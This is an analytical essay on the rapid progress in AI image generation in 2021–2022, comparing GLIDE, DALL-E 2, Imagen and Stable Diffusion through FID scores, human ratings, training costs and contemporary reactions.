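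The team froze T5-XXL, so training on pictures did not change it. This reduced the computation needed, because the program could convert each caption into numbers once and store the results.

Saharia and colleagues tried five sizes of T5 with the same image network, and separately enlarged the image network from 300 million adjustable numbers to 2 billion. Enlarging either network helped, but enlarging the language model helped much more, and it improved both how the pictures looked and how well they matched the prompt. They also compared T5-XXL with CLIP's text network. The two did about equally well on simple captions, but raters preferred T5-XXL on a set of harder prompts.

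The Imagen paper calls text-only language models "surprisingly effective" at encoding prompts for image generation, so even specialists had not fully expected this result. Part of the progress in image generation therefore came from research on language. Someone who followed only image generation research in 2020 could have missed that a large part of Imagen already existed, built for other purposes.

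### Stable Diffusion

Rombach and colleagues wanted to reduce the computing power that diffusion models needed. They pointed out that training the most powerful ones of the time would have taken a single graphics processor 150 to 1,000 days, and that making 50,000 pictures could take five days. Most of the information in a digital picture is detail too fine for people to notice, such as the exact shade of each grain of sand, and an ordinary diffusion model uses computing power on all of it.

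Latent diffusion removes this detail first. An encoder network learns to compress pictures, and a decoder network learns to restore them. The diffusion model then trains only on compressed pictures. To make a new picture, the model removes noise from a compressed one, and the decoder converts the result into pixels in a single pass.

The savings are easy to calculate for Stable Diffusion. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel:

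512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers

The encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers for every position:

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers

Stable Diffusion compresses each patch of 8 by 8 pixels from 192 numbers to four, which is 48 times fewer. For a 512 by 512 image, its diffusion model therefore works on a 64 by 64 grid. This is the same size as the small picture DALL-E 2 generates first, but each position holds a compressed patch instead of one pixel. Stable Diffusion can turn this grid into the full image without any further diffusion models.

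The first DALL-E kept only a single code for a patch of this size. Four numbers that can take any value preserve much more detail, so the restored picture is sharper. To avoid blur, the team also trained the encoder and decoder against a second network, as in a GAN, so the technique some people had expected to produce the breakthrough did contribute to it.

To find the best amount of compression, the team trained models that shrank each side of the image by factors of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, each on one graphics processor of the same type. Training was slow with little or no compression. At a factor of 32, the pictures soon stopped improving because the encoder had discarded too much detail. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well, and after two million training steps the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points better than the one with no compression.

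The December 2021 paper already included a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion parameters. For Stable Diffusion, the same researchers used CLIP's text network without training it further. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by Rombach and Esser, credits this idea to the Imagen paper. Google had not released Imagen's code, but three months after the paper appeared, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, which used one of Imagen's main ideas.

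In their 2021 paper, which has a heading beginning with the word "Democratizing", Rombach and his co-authors wrote that they wanted to make diffusion models accessible to people without huge computing resources. This was a goal rather than a forecast, but it shows that researchers were deliberately working towards cheap, widely available image generation.

Midjourney's developers had kept quiet about its methods, but it probably used diffusion too, since most other systems did. Its pictures alone can't show whether it did, because Parti made comparable ones without diffusion.

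### Where the pictures came from

All these systems needed huge numbers of captioned pictures. OpenAI had its own collection, but most outsiders had nothing similar until LAION, the research group that supported Stable Diffusion, published links to pictures on the web and the accompanying text. LAION-400M contains about 400 million image-text pairs, and the later LAION-5B contains more than five billion.

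| System | What reads the prompt | Captioned pictures used to train the generator |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | A text network trained along with the image network | About 250 million |
| DALL-E 2 | CLIP, the prior and a text network like GLIDE's | About 250 million |
| Imagen | T5-XXL, frozen | About 460 million of Google's own and 400 million from LAION |
| Stable Diffusion | CLIP's text network, frozen | Parts of LAION-5B, starting with about 2 billion with English text |

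More training data did not always produce better images. OpenAI trained the CLIP model inside DALL-E 2 on about 650 million pictures, but training the generator on the noisier ones as well made its results worse.

Stable Diffusion's developers began training it on a messy collection of pictures and became more selective. According to the CompVis model card, the model trained first on small versions of the two billion English pairs, then on 170 million high-resolution pictures, and finally on pictures that a program estimated people would rate above 5 for attractiveness. The last of the four versions on the model card had trained for about 1.17 million steps of 2,048 pictures each, or 2.4 billion pictures counting repeats.

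Frey and Osborne had thought that the value people see in a picture was too hard to encode. The attractiveness score came closer to measuring it than CLIP's scores did. It is a crude measure of taste and probably favours pictures that many people mildly like over ones that a few people love, but using it still made the output more appealing.

Using the open web also caused problems. LAION-5B contained adult material, and the developers had not removed duplicates, so the model partly memorised some pictures that appeared many times. The captions were mostly in English, and the model's images often defaulted to white and Western culture.

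### What training cost

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said Stable Diffusion was trained on 256 A100s, which are graphics processors for data centres. The training took about 150,000 processor-hours in total, or a little over 24 days if all 256 ran at once. He put the market price at about $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*.

Other sources give lower figures. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, cites Mostaque for a cost of around $300,000. *Stretching Each Dollar* describes a model that cost $1,890 to train and reports that this is 118 times less than Stable Diffusion, which implies about $223,000 for Stable Diffusion. The sources may have assumed different prices for the same amount of computing, since dividing the earlier figure and these two by 150,000 hours gives $4, $2 and about $1.50 per hour. None of the totals seems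 to include salaries or the cost of collecting the data.

Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million A100 hours, which would be $4 million at his price. This is weak evidence, since he was an outsider guessing about a competitor. But a startup could afford even the highest figure for Stable Diffusion. Carla's 10% made sense if only a few large companies could afford such a system, because those companies had reasons to restrict access. Once it cost less than a million dollars, public access required only one organisation willing to give its model away.

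The price then fell quickly. Clark reports that Mosaic, a company specialising in efficient training, cut the cost of a comparable model to $160,000 within months and below $50,000 by May 2023. The $1,890 model learned from only 37 million pictures, some of them computer-generated. Like many image models of 2025 and 2026, it removes noise with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The basic method has lasted, though, and *Generative Models* still explains guidance much as Ho and Salimans did.

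### What people did with the weights

People with access to the weights could change how the program worked, while users of DALL-E 2 were limited to the features that OpenAI offered. In the most popular early example, the program starts from a user's own picture with some noise added, instead of from pure noise. With a lot of noise, only the rough layout survives, so a child's drawing of a castle can become a detailed painting. With a little noise, the picture keeps most of its content and changes mainly in style. Nichol and colleagues had already shown this technique with GLIDE, but the public could not use the full version.

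Within six days of Stable Diffusion's release, Willison reported, a Reddit user had run a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the program frame by frame, with the prompt "3D render". The user added only a little noise, so each frame stayed recognisable, and set the guidance weight to 30, four times the 7.5 in one of CompVis's examples. Willison found the resulting rough 3D-style animation "pretty stunning for a shell script and a two word prompt". By then, someone else had published instructions for running the model on an Apple laptop.

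OpenAI had expected people to combine models in this way. Before releasing the small version of GLIDE, OpenAI's researchers tested it with CLIP in one of Katherine Crowson's public programs. The combination could produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images because CLIP, unlike the small GLIDE, had not been trained on filtered data. The researchers released the small GLIDE anyway, after finding that CLIP produced pictures of about the same quality when paired with a diffusion model that was already public.

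## How large the jump was

The size of the jump depends on the measure and on which earlier system is used for comparison. DALL-E 2 was far ahead of the first DALL-E but only slightly ahead of GLIDE, which OpenAI had described four months earlier, and it was worse than GLIDE in one respect. Researchers compared systems mainly with a statistical score called FID and by asking people which of two pictures they preferred.

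### What FID measures

To calculate the FID (Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better), researchers run a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones through Inception v3, as *Progressive Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. Inception is an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a long list of numbers. They then fit a many-dimensional bell curve to each set of lists and calculate the distance between the two curves:

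FID = ‖μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>g</sub>‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>r</sub> + Σ<sub>g</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>r</sub>Σ<sub>g</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

Here μ<sub>r</sub> and μ<sub>g</sub> are the average lists for the real and generated pictures. Each Σ is a table of how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together, and Tr adds up a table's diagonal. If Inception produced only one number per picture, the formula would shrink to

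FID = (μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>g</sub>)² + (σ<sub>r</sub> − σ<sub>g</sub>)²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

Suppose that the one number measures how much greenery a picture contains, and that real photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Three imaginary generators would score as follows:

| Generator | Average | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too green, not varied enough | 6 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
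| Makes the same average picture every time | 5 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Matches the photographs on both | 5 | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The second generator scores worst, because FID penalises a lack of variety. The third gets a perfect score even if it draws a forest when asked for soup and soup when asked for a forest. Swapping the two pictures changes neither the average nor the spread, so the mistake doesn't affect the score.

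*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) lists other problems: Inception's numbers describe a picture poorly, FID assumes they follow a bell curve, and the estimate is biased and needs many pictures.

### Scores on COCO

To compare systems, researchers usually took 30,000 captions from COCO, a public set of captioned photographs. A typical caption is "A city street line with brick buildings and trees". Each system made a picture for every caption, and the researchers calculated the FID between these pictures and COCO's photographs. They tested some systems zero-shot, meaning that the system had not trained on other photographs from COCO, as some had.

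| System | Year | FID, trained on COCO | FID, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 2017 | 35.49 | |
| DM-GAN | 2019 | 32.64 | |
| DF-GAN | 2020 | 21.42 | |
| First DALL-E | January 2021 | | about 28 |
| XMC-GAN | 2021 | 9.33 | |
| CogView | May 2021 | | 27.1 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | March 2022 | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | | 10.39 |
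| Imagen | May 2022 | | 7.27 |
| Parti | 2022 | 3.22 | 7.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | | 9.22 |

Most of these figures appear in the DALL-E 2 paper by Ramesh and colleagues. Those for CogView and Parti come from a table in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and the one for Stable Diffusion comes from *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023). LAFITE is a GAN, like the systems with GAN in their names. CogView (from a Chinese team) and Make-A-Scene (from Meta) predict a picture token by token, as the first DALL-E did.

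Small differences in the table mean little, because the teams did not all run the test the same way. For example, Nichol and colleagues made COCO's photographs square by cropping them, whereas most earlier teams had squeezed them.

### Why some GANs scored better than DALL-E 2

XMC-GAN and LAFITE both had better scores in 2021 than DALL-E 2 had in 2022, mainly because they had trained on COCO and so had learned what its photographs look like. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that LAFITE scored 8.12 after training on COCO and 26.94 after training on a different collection, where lower is better. That gap of almost 19 points is bigger than the improvement from the first DALL-E to DALL-E 2.

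Training on COCO can improve a model's COCO score while making its pictures worse. *CogView2* (2022) reports that extra training on COCO lowered its model's FID, where lower is better, from 24.0 to 17.5. The pictures became closer to COCO's in style, but people rated them lower than before. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) still reports a COCO score, but argues that the test favours models whose training data resembles COCO. Most of its training captions average about 100 tokens, compared with 17 for COCO's, and many of its training pictures are stylised art.

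FID also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt, as the soup example suggests. *Make-A-Scene* (Gafni, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) reports an FID of 2.47 between two sets of COCO's own photographs. A program that answered every prompt with a random COCO photograph would therefore score better than every system in the table, although almost none of its pictures would match their prompts.

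Sharper, larger pictures don't necessarily get a better FID score. Gafni and colleagues built a 512 by 512 pixel version of Make-A-Scene. Raters preferred its image quality to that of the 256 by 256 version 62% of the time, but its FID was worse, at 8.70 instead of 7.55.

The scores come from different settings than the pictures people liked best. Nichol and colleagues calculated GLIDE's FID with a guidance weight of 1.5, which gave the lowest number, but showed people pictures made with a weight of 3, which raters preferred. DALL-E 2 and Imagen got their scores with weights of 1.25 and 1.35, so their most admired pictures probably came from different settings too.

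### The first DALL-E's score

OpenAI's researchers put the first DALL-E's FID at about 28, but Google's Imagen paper (Saharia et al.) lists it as 17.89 without explaining the difference. The improvement from DALL-E to DALL-E 2 was 7.5 points by Google's figure and more than twice that by OpenAI's.

Google's figure is probably a mistake. The 2021 paper on the first DALL-E, by Ramesh and colleagues, gave its scores only in a graph, so later teams had no exact numbers to copy. Zhou and colleagues list an FID of 27.50 and an Inception Score of 17.90 for DALL-E, and *CogView2* gives the same figures. The Inception Score is a different measure, for which higher is better. Someone at Google seems to have put DALL-E's Inception Score in the FID column.

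The 2021 paper also fits this explanation. Ramesh and colleagues wrote that DALL-E's FID was "within 2 points" of the best earlier system's, which suggests that it was slightly worse. A score of 17.89 would have beaten the published scores of all three GANs in their comparison. A score of 28 would have been more than two points worse than DF-GAN's published 21.42, but the team recalculated the GANs' scores for its graph, so they may have differed from the published ones.

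The lower figure spread anyway, and *A Novel Sampling Scheme for Text- and Image-Conditional Image Synthesis* (2022) repeated it in November. Meta's researchers listed a third figure, 34.60, which probably comes from a copy of DALL-E they trained themselves. Their copy was a third the size of the original, and they did not pick its best pictures.

| FID given for the first DALL-E | Improvement to DALL-E 2's 10.39 |
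|---|---|
| 17.89 (Google) | 42% |
| About 28 (OpenAI) | 63% |
| 34.60 (Meta) | 70% |

### Which pictures people preferred

Human ratings avoid many of FID's problems, and Jayasumana calls them the "gold standard". In most of these tests, raters saw one picture from each of two systems and chose the one that looked more realistic or better matched the caption. A score of 50% means the two systems tied.

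| Comparison | More realistic | Better match to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| First DALL-E against DF-GAN | 90% | 93% |
| GLIDE against first DALL-E | 87% | 69% |
| Make-A-Scene against Meta's copy of DALL-E | 81% | 66% |
| DALL-E 2 against GLIDE | 49% | 45% |

FID can be misleading, as the first row shows. DALL-E's score was no better than DF-GAN's, yet people overwhelmingly preferred its pictures. Ramesh and colleagues blamed the score on DALL-E's compression, which removed fine detail. When they blurred all the pictures slightly, including the real ones, DALL-E had the best FID by about 6 points.

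The 90% figure exaggerates the difference because it counts majority votes among five raters. If each rater had a 75% chance of choosing DALL-E's picture, a majority of the five would choose it about 90% of the time. DALL-E also had an advantage because each of its pictures was the best of 512 attempts.

#### GLIDE against the first DALL-E

Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E in several ways. These are the results for the DALL-E setting that made the contest closest:

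| Conditions | GLIDE more realistic | GLIDE matches caption better |
|---|---|---|
| No selection for either system | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP selects DALL-E's best attempts | 87% | 69% |
| The same, with GLIDE's pictures blurred | 66% | 61% |

Using CLIP to select DALL-E's pictures made them match the captions better but did not make them look more real. In the last row, the team put GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's compression, which made them as blurry as DALL-E's. GLIDE still won 66% of the realism comparisons, down from 87%, so much of its lead came from sharpness.

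#### DALL-E 2 against GLIDE

Raters preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE 48.9% of the time for realism and 45.3% of the time for matching the caption, each with a margin of error of about three points. DALL-E 2 therefore tied on realism and narrowly lost on caption matching, but it won clearly on variety. Raters compared two grids of 16 pictures, one from each system, made from the same caption, and chose DALL-E 2's grid as the more diverse 70.5% of the time.

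These results also allow a rough estimate of how DALL-E 2 would have done against the first DALL-E. On realism, GLIDE's odds of beating DALL-E were 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, and DALL-E 2's odds of beating GLIDE were 0.489 / 0.511, or 0.96 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 6.4 to 1, so DALL-E 2 would win about 86% of the time. The same calculation for captions gives 65%. Preferences may not combine this way in practice, but the estimate suggests that GLIDE already had almost all of DALL-E 2's lead in realism.

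#### Imagen against photographs

Google's researchers set Imagen a harder test by comparing it with real photographs from COCO. Raters saw a photograph and a picture that Imagen had made from the same caption, and chose Imagen's as the more realistic 39.5% of the time. When the team left out captions that mentioned people, this rose to 43.9%. (The text of the paper has 39.2% and 43.6%, slightly different from its table.)

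Imagen would have scored 50% if raters could never tell which picture was real. Its score of 39.5% would result if they recognised the photograph in 21% of cases and guessed in the rest. For pictures without people, that share would be about 12%. Imagen did even better at matching pictures to captions. Raters judged whether each caption described its picture accurately, and on a scale from 0 to 100, Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the photographs 91.9.

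Imagen's match with photographs was impressive, but the pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, which hides small flaws, and COCO's captions are fairly easy descriptions of ordinary scenes. The test could not show how well Imagen would handle less ordinary requests.

### DrawBench

Saharia and colleagues created DrawBench to test such requests. It has 200 prompts in 11 categories, including these:

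| What the prompts test | Example |
|---|---|
| Colours | "A black apple and a green backpack." |
| Counting | "Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass." |
| Position | "A stop sign on the right of a refrigerator." |
| Unlikely situations | "A horse riding an astronaut." |
| Writing | "A sign that says 'Text to Image'." |
| Misspelled words | "Tcennis rpacket." |

Other categories contain rare words and long descriptions. The team also borrowed prompts from the first DALL-E paper, Reddit and outside researchers who had tested DALL-E 2.

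For each prompt, raters saw eight pictures from each of two systems, none of them hand-picked. They said which set had better pictures and which matched the prompt better, or that they had no preference. Each category had 25 raters, for a total of 275 in a full comparison.

| Imagen against | Categories where raters preferred its picture quality | Categories where they preferred its match to the prompt |
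|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| GLIDE | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Raters also strongly preferred Imagen to the hobbyists' VQGAN+CLIP. This comparison helps show how the jump looked to the public, since they had not been able to use the first DALL-E or the full GLIDE.

Google's team chose the prompts and ran the comparison, so the results may be somewhat biased towards Imagen, though the borrowed prompts reduce that concern somewhat. Saharia and colleagues also reported a result unrelated to Imagen's success. GLIDE, OpenAI's little-known system of December 2021, was considerably better at binding (giving each object the right colour) than DALL-E 2, its famous successor of April 2022.

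### How much had happened by December 2021

Zero-shot FID scores hardly changed for most of 2021. The first DALL-E scored about 28 in January, *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported 27.1 in May, and LAFITE reached 26.94 in November. In December, GLIDE improved the score to 12.24.

The score improved by about 20.7 points from the first DALL-E to Imagen. GLIDE, released in December 2021, accounts for 15.8 of those points, or roughly three-quarters. Its share rises to about 90% if the comparison ends at DALL-E 2 instead.

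But lowering FID by a point may be harder when the score is already low. Another measure is each system's distance from the 2.47 that real photographs scored. The first DALL-E was about 25.5 points away, GLIDE 9.8 and Imagen 4.8. GLIDE closed about 62% of DALL-E's gap, and Imagen closed about half of what remained. By this measure 2022 was a big year too, though mostly because of Imagen, which the public couldn't use.

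Human ratings suggest that GLIDE had already reached DALL-E 2's level of realism in December 2021, so a specialist who read the GLIDE paper over Christmas had seen pictures of that standard. Most people had not, and in March 2022 those who followed the subject at all knew only the first DALL-E's published examples and the blurry pictures from tools such as WOMBO Dream. When OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April, they saw fifteen months of progress at once.

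DALL-E 2 did bring improvements that COCO scores don't measure, most obviously in image size. Its pictures, like Imagen's, were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, big enough for an illustration on a web page, whereas GLIDE's were the size of a large thumbnail. Meta's Make-A-Scene had reached 512 by 512 only a couple of weeks before DALL-E 2.

Variety also improved, as the 70.5% figure shows. This matters because a user who dislikes the first picture of a corgi can ask for another, which helps only if the next one is different.

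The evidence for a wider range of styles is weaker. GLIDE could already make pixel art and imitate particular painters. To compare GLIDE and DALL-E 2 on art, Ramesh and colleagues had GPT-3 write 512 captions for imaginary artworks, then used a program trained on people's ratings to predict how attractive each system's pictures were. Stronger guidance raised both systems' scores, but only GLIDE's pictures became less varied, as with the vases of roses. DALL-E 2's advantage was probably that it could make attractive pictures in many styles without making them all alike.

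## How researchers and commentators reacted

People who had not read about GLIDE had more reason to be astonished by DALL-E 2 than people who had. The most useful reactions therefore come from people who also said what they had expected, as several did.

### Researchers who had expected less by 2022

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer-graphics researcher who had written painting programs, was finishing a paper on computers and creativity when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The paper pointed out that existing programs that paint with simulated brush strokes have fixed styles. In May, he called this point "still technically true but now irrelevant" in *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2*, because DALL-E 2 could imitate many styles without simulating brush strokes.

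The manuscript is useful evidence because he drafted it before he saw the pictures. It described the programs of the time and made no prediction on this point. But people seldom include a point in a paper if they expect it to be out of date before publication, so he presumably thought such a system was unlikely to appear that spring. He was surprised by how soon it appeared.

His first trials impressed him. When he asked for candid Polaroids of a polar bear's holiday, he got a realistic bear in an awkward snapshot with the right faded colours, and a request for a clown brunch produced ten good, very different pictures. After generating a series of paintings, including one of Seattle in the style of Odilon Redon, he decided that DALL-E 2 painted better than he did and better than any painting algorithm he had developed. He had not seen so many things done well by earlier systems, which had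 produced either vague artistic images or realistic ones of a few subjects.

Hertzmann also saw a reason to discount other people's amazement, because hundreds of users were typing in prompts and only the best results went viral. When a colleague wanted a picture of a robot arm pouring her coffee, DALL-E 2 usually included everything she had asked for but mixed it up. It turned the woman into a robot, had her pour the coffee herself, or gave her three arms. He got some good versions after a lot of trial and error. People who saw only the shared pictures in April were therefore surprised partly because they wrongly assumed DALL-E 2 could get such a request right the first time.

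Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more explicit about the date. In June, he wrote in *OpenAI!* that he "didn't predict that machine learning models this impressive would exist by 2022", and that most of his readers probably hadn't either. His sceptical 2008 post *The Singularity Is Far* lends this some support, though it was about machines surpassing people in general, not about pictures. His surprise had also built up over two years, since he was thinking of GPT-3, from 2020, as much as of DALL-E 2.

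Aaronson was announcing that he would spend a year working at OpenAI, which gave him a reason to praise its products but less reason to admit that he had not foreseen them.

#### An abrupt change

In a blog post on 1 October looking back on the year, machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote that diffusion's effect on machine learning as a whole seemed "pretty discontinous" [sic] to him. He compared it to the effect of ResNet, a 2015 network design that much of the field adopted.

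The COCO scores support Irpan's view that the improvement was abrupt, but their sharpest change came with GLIDE, four months before the public noticed. This timing fits his explanation that guidance, which GLIDE used, was the "key piece" that made the better pictures possible.

He found it just as strange how quickly people got used to the pictures. Six months after the announcement, he had seen people use "DALL-E" as an insult for a film poster. "This still feels crazy to me?" he wrote. His observation gives reason to doubt later testimony, because a person who had stopped finding the pictures remarkable by October would have had trouble remembering in 2024 how unlikely they had seemed in March 2022.

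The jump in image generation surprised Irpan, and he came to expect more like it. Nothing about diffusion is specific to pictures, so he expected it to spread to sound, video and 3D models, wherever huge numbers of people had already put material online for free. He thought researchers had at least two years of obvious improvements ahead of them. He expected these to reach wider public awareness in "about a year or two", and people to be unprepared again.

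### The people who built DALL-E 2

Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on the first DALL-E and co-invented DALL-E 2, spoke to VentureBeat (2023) for an article published on 5 January, nine months after DALL-E 2 launched. He said he had known that the technology would become useful to consumers but was "still surprised by how quickly". He had expected DALL-E 2 to be just an update and had not foreseen that people would already find it useful.

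Hindsight bias makes his claim to have known the direction less credible than his surprise at the speed. His 2021 paper partly supports that claim, since it suggested that scale might bring further progress.

He was also surprised by how well one technique worked. When his colleague Alex Nichol first tried guidance without a separate recognition network, "none of us were expecting such a drastic improvement in the results", Ramesh said. Nichol's team had already used this kind of guidance in GLIDE, so this must have happened in 2021, months before people outside OpenAI were astonished.

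Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that diffusion was a breakthrough "most of us working in the area did not see". This too is about technique, and someone could have missed diffusion and still expected good pictures from another method, as Gwern had with GANs. Her remark fits 2020 better than early 2022, when researchers could already read the papers on GLIDE and latent diffusion.

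### People who said it was no surprise

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told VentureBeat that it had been clear "for years" that this future was coming fast. He recalled telling a journalist in 2016 that within a few years people would be able to describe any image they wanted and AI would produce it. His example was an image of Donald Trump smirking as he took a bribe from Putin.

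If the journalist printed Clune's remark in 2016, it was one of the best forecasts anyone made. It predicted pictures of any subject from written descriptions within "a few" years, and six is only a little longer than that. Without the printed version, we have only a recollection from after the prediction came true. Clune did have good reason for optimism in 2016, though, because his team had just made what he considered the first synthetic pictures that were hard to tell from real ones.

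Some bystanders took the same line within days of the launch. In an online discussion of DALL-E 2's first samples, one participant thought the quality of the pictures shouldn't surprise anybody, but wondered whether it would shock the general public and governments, because people think of art as hard for computers. It is easy to claim to have expected such pictures after seeing them, and the participant cited no earlier forecast.

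Another participant said progress seemed sudden because laboratories tend to bunch their announcements around the big research conferences, three or four times a year, and people stop paying attention after two or three big announcements at once. During the quiet months in between, some observers decide that the field has stalled. When the next results arrive, people become too alarmed, then within a month they worry too little.

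Suppose a field produces 12 important results a year and a casual reader can take in three a month. If one comes out every month, the reader notices all 12 and sees steady progress. If they come out in three batches of four, the reader notices only nine and may conclude in the months between batches that nothing is happening. The reader is then more startled by each batch and less well informed about the year.

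The week of DALL-E 2's announcement was crowded. Google had just described PaLM, a large language model that could explain jokes, and researchers were also demonstrating robots that used language models to plan their actions. It is less clear that conferences caused the crowding. Another forum user looked for a submission deadline that would explain the timing and couldn't find a convincing one. The explanation also fits AI in general better than it fits image generation. Bunched announcements can make steady progress look uneven, but the COCO scores were in fact flat for most of 2021.

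### What journalists compared it with

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, got access to DALL-E 2 in June. In *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, he called it "a radical leap forward" from the January 2021 version, but did not mention GLIDE. He tried prompts such as a bulldog dressed as a wizard and a cinnamon bun with googly eyes, and kept swearing out loud and laughing at how good the results were.

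Newton put DALL-E 2 on a list of technologies that split the world into before and after, along with embedded YouTube videos, the song-recognition app Shazam and Uber. An ordinary person can use all of these without understanding them, so his surprise was largely about how people could use the technology. The split hadn't fully happened yet, since only a few thousand people had access to DALL-E 2 and OpenAI told him it had not decided whether to release it more widely. But he was sure that similar tools would emerge with looser rules about what people could make, and Stable Diffusion appeared that August.

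Willison (2022), in *First impressions of DALL-E, generating images from text*, described his own trials about two weeks later. He typed a description of a photograph he had taken of his dog and got a picture close enough that he wrote "OK, wow." He had less luck with a heavy metal album cover on which the band members were pelicans made of lightning. His attempts to get usable website designs failed.

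Willison wrote that such tools had taken "an astonishing leap forward in the past few years". He had also called the first DALL-E astonishing on the day OpenAI announced it. Willison had been following closely and was evidently as impressed as Newton, but he saw a leap that took years. This suggests that the leap seemed to happen all at once in April 2022 partly because some people had not followed the progress in between.

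Kevin Roose (2022), a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, wrote in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* on 24 August that some progress in AI is slow and steady, but that at other times it feels "more like the flick of a switch". He too compared DALL-E 2 with the first DALL-E. But he was writing about AI in general, and his other examples included GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, so his column is weak evidence that he found progress in image generation more sudden than progress elsewhere in AI.

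Roose quoted Jack Clark, a co-chair of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field. Clark said that progress had once been obvious mostly to insiders who kept up with papers and conferences, but that laypeople could now sense it too. "It feels like we're going from spring to summer," he said.

Surprise about the order of automation appeared when a writer's own job was involved. In *Will DALL-E the AI Artist Take My Job?*, a photo editor at *New York Magazine* recalled never having worried about automation, because the work seemed "too complex and messy — too human" for a machine. DALL-E 2 changed that. The editor had believed what Frey and Osborne's readers believed, and the change matches the reversal that Altman described on launch day. The account is a recollection, though only a few months old. It also concerns a whole job rather than a single task, so the editor's earlier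 confidence may have been better founded than it seemed that summer.

Other commentators reacted without saying what they had expected. A VentureBeat reporter described a familiar "cold sweat" on reading Roose's column, but someone who had fully expected the advances could have felt the same way.

### Small laboratories

In October the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth (2022) published their yearly survey of the field, *State of AI Report 2022*. They were struck more by who had made the image generators than by the pictures. Stability AI and Midjourney, which they called "small, previously unknown labs", had matched OpenAI and Google within months and made their models publicly available, and Midjourney was already profitable.

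They called this a fundamental shift, because the accepted view had been that the laboratories with the most money, data and talent would keep producing the breakthroughs. They were surprised by how the advance came about, as was Carla, who had doubted the public release more than the technology.

Image generation itself did not surprise Benaich. He told VentureBeat that GANs had begun to show in 2014 how AI could make images from scratch.

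Stable Diffusion scored slightly better than DALL-E 2 on COCO, so "similar capability" is a fair description by that measure. Irpan thought it common in machine learning for separate groups to reach the same good ideas within a few months, so he would not have found it remarkable that several similar systems appeared at once. But the small laboratories relied on work by the large ones. Stable Diffusion used OpenAI's CLIP and an idea from Imagen, although latent diffusion itself came from outside the large companies. The events of 2022 are good evidence that a small group could catch up cheaply once the main ideas were public, but weaker evidence that small groups would come up with most of the ideas.

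Benaich and Hogarth also noted that AI hardware was as concentrated as ever, since nearly everybody depended on Nvidia's chips. A forecast that a few companies would control AI would therefore have been right about hardware, though not about models.

### Did the pictures change forecasts of AI in general?

Some people took DALL-E 2 as a sign that much more powerful AI was close. They usually called this artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who distrusted this interpretation, wrote in *Horse rides astronaut* that 45 minutes after announcing DALL-E 2, Altman tweeted that AGI was going to be "wild".

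The most dramatic change of forecast came within days. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quoted a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. The post's author saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and called for leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound an alarm. On 10 April the author apologised and withdrew the call, but stood by the odds for AI of roughly human ability.

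The post based its odds on "the past week's worth of papers" and linked to four pieces of work, including DALL-E 2 and PaLM. Readers can't tell from such a statement how much the images contributed. If two announcements together triple a person's odds, DALL-E 2 might have doubled them and PaLM raised them by another half, or PaLM might account for the whole increase.

The same problem affects a broader account from August 2022, *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. It listed PaLM's jokes, DALL-E 2's grasp of artistic styles and a system for combining models as shocking advances, and credited them together with moving the median forecast for AGI on the website Metaculus from 2055 to 2040. Its author also asked trusted people interested in AI safety whether they had changed their estimates of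 when AI would transform society. Several reported no change, several reported a small one, and only two had moved their dates significantly earlier. The author's impression was that the group's median had become two to five years earlier.

Those answers suggest that people who already expected fast progress learned less from 2022 than the wider public did, but the poll was informal and the respondents were the author's acquaintances. The article also gave a reason for shorter forecasts that was unrelated to images. In one year, the best score on a set of hard school mathematics problems had risen from 7% to 50%, more than professional forecasters had expected in five years.

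Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the clearest numerical change in expectations. Roose reported that she had once given a 15% chance that AI would bring about large economic and social changes by 2036, such as the loss of most white-collar jobs, and had raised it to 35%. Her odds roughly tripled, from about 0.18 to 0.54. She cited the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3, which writes text.

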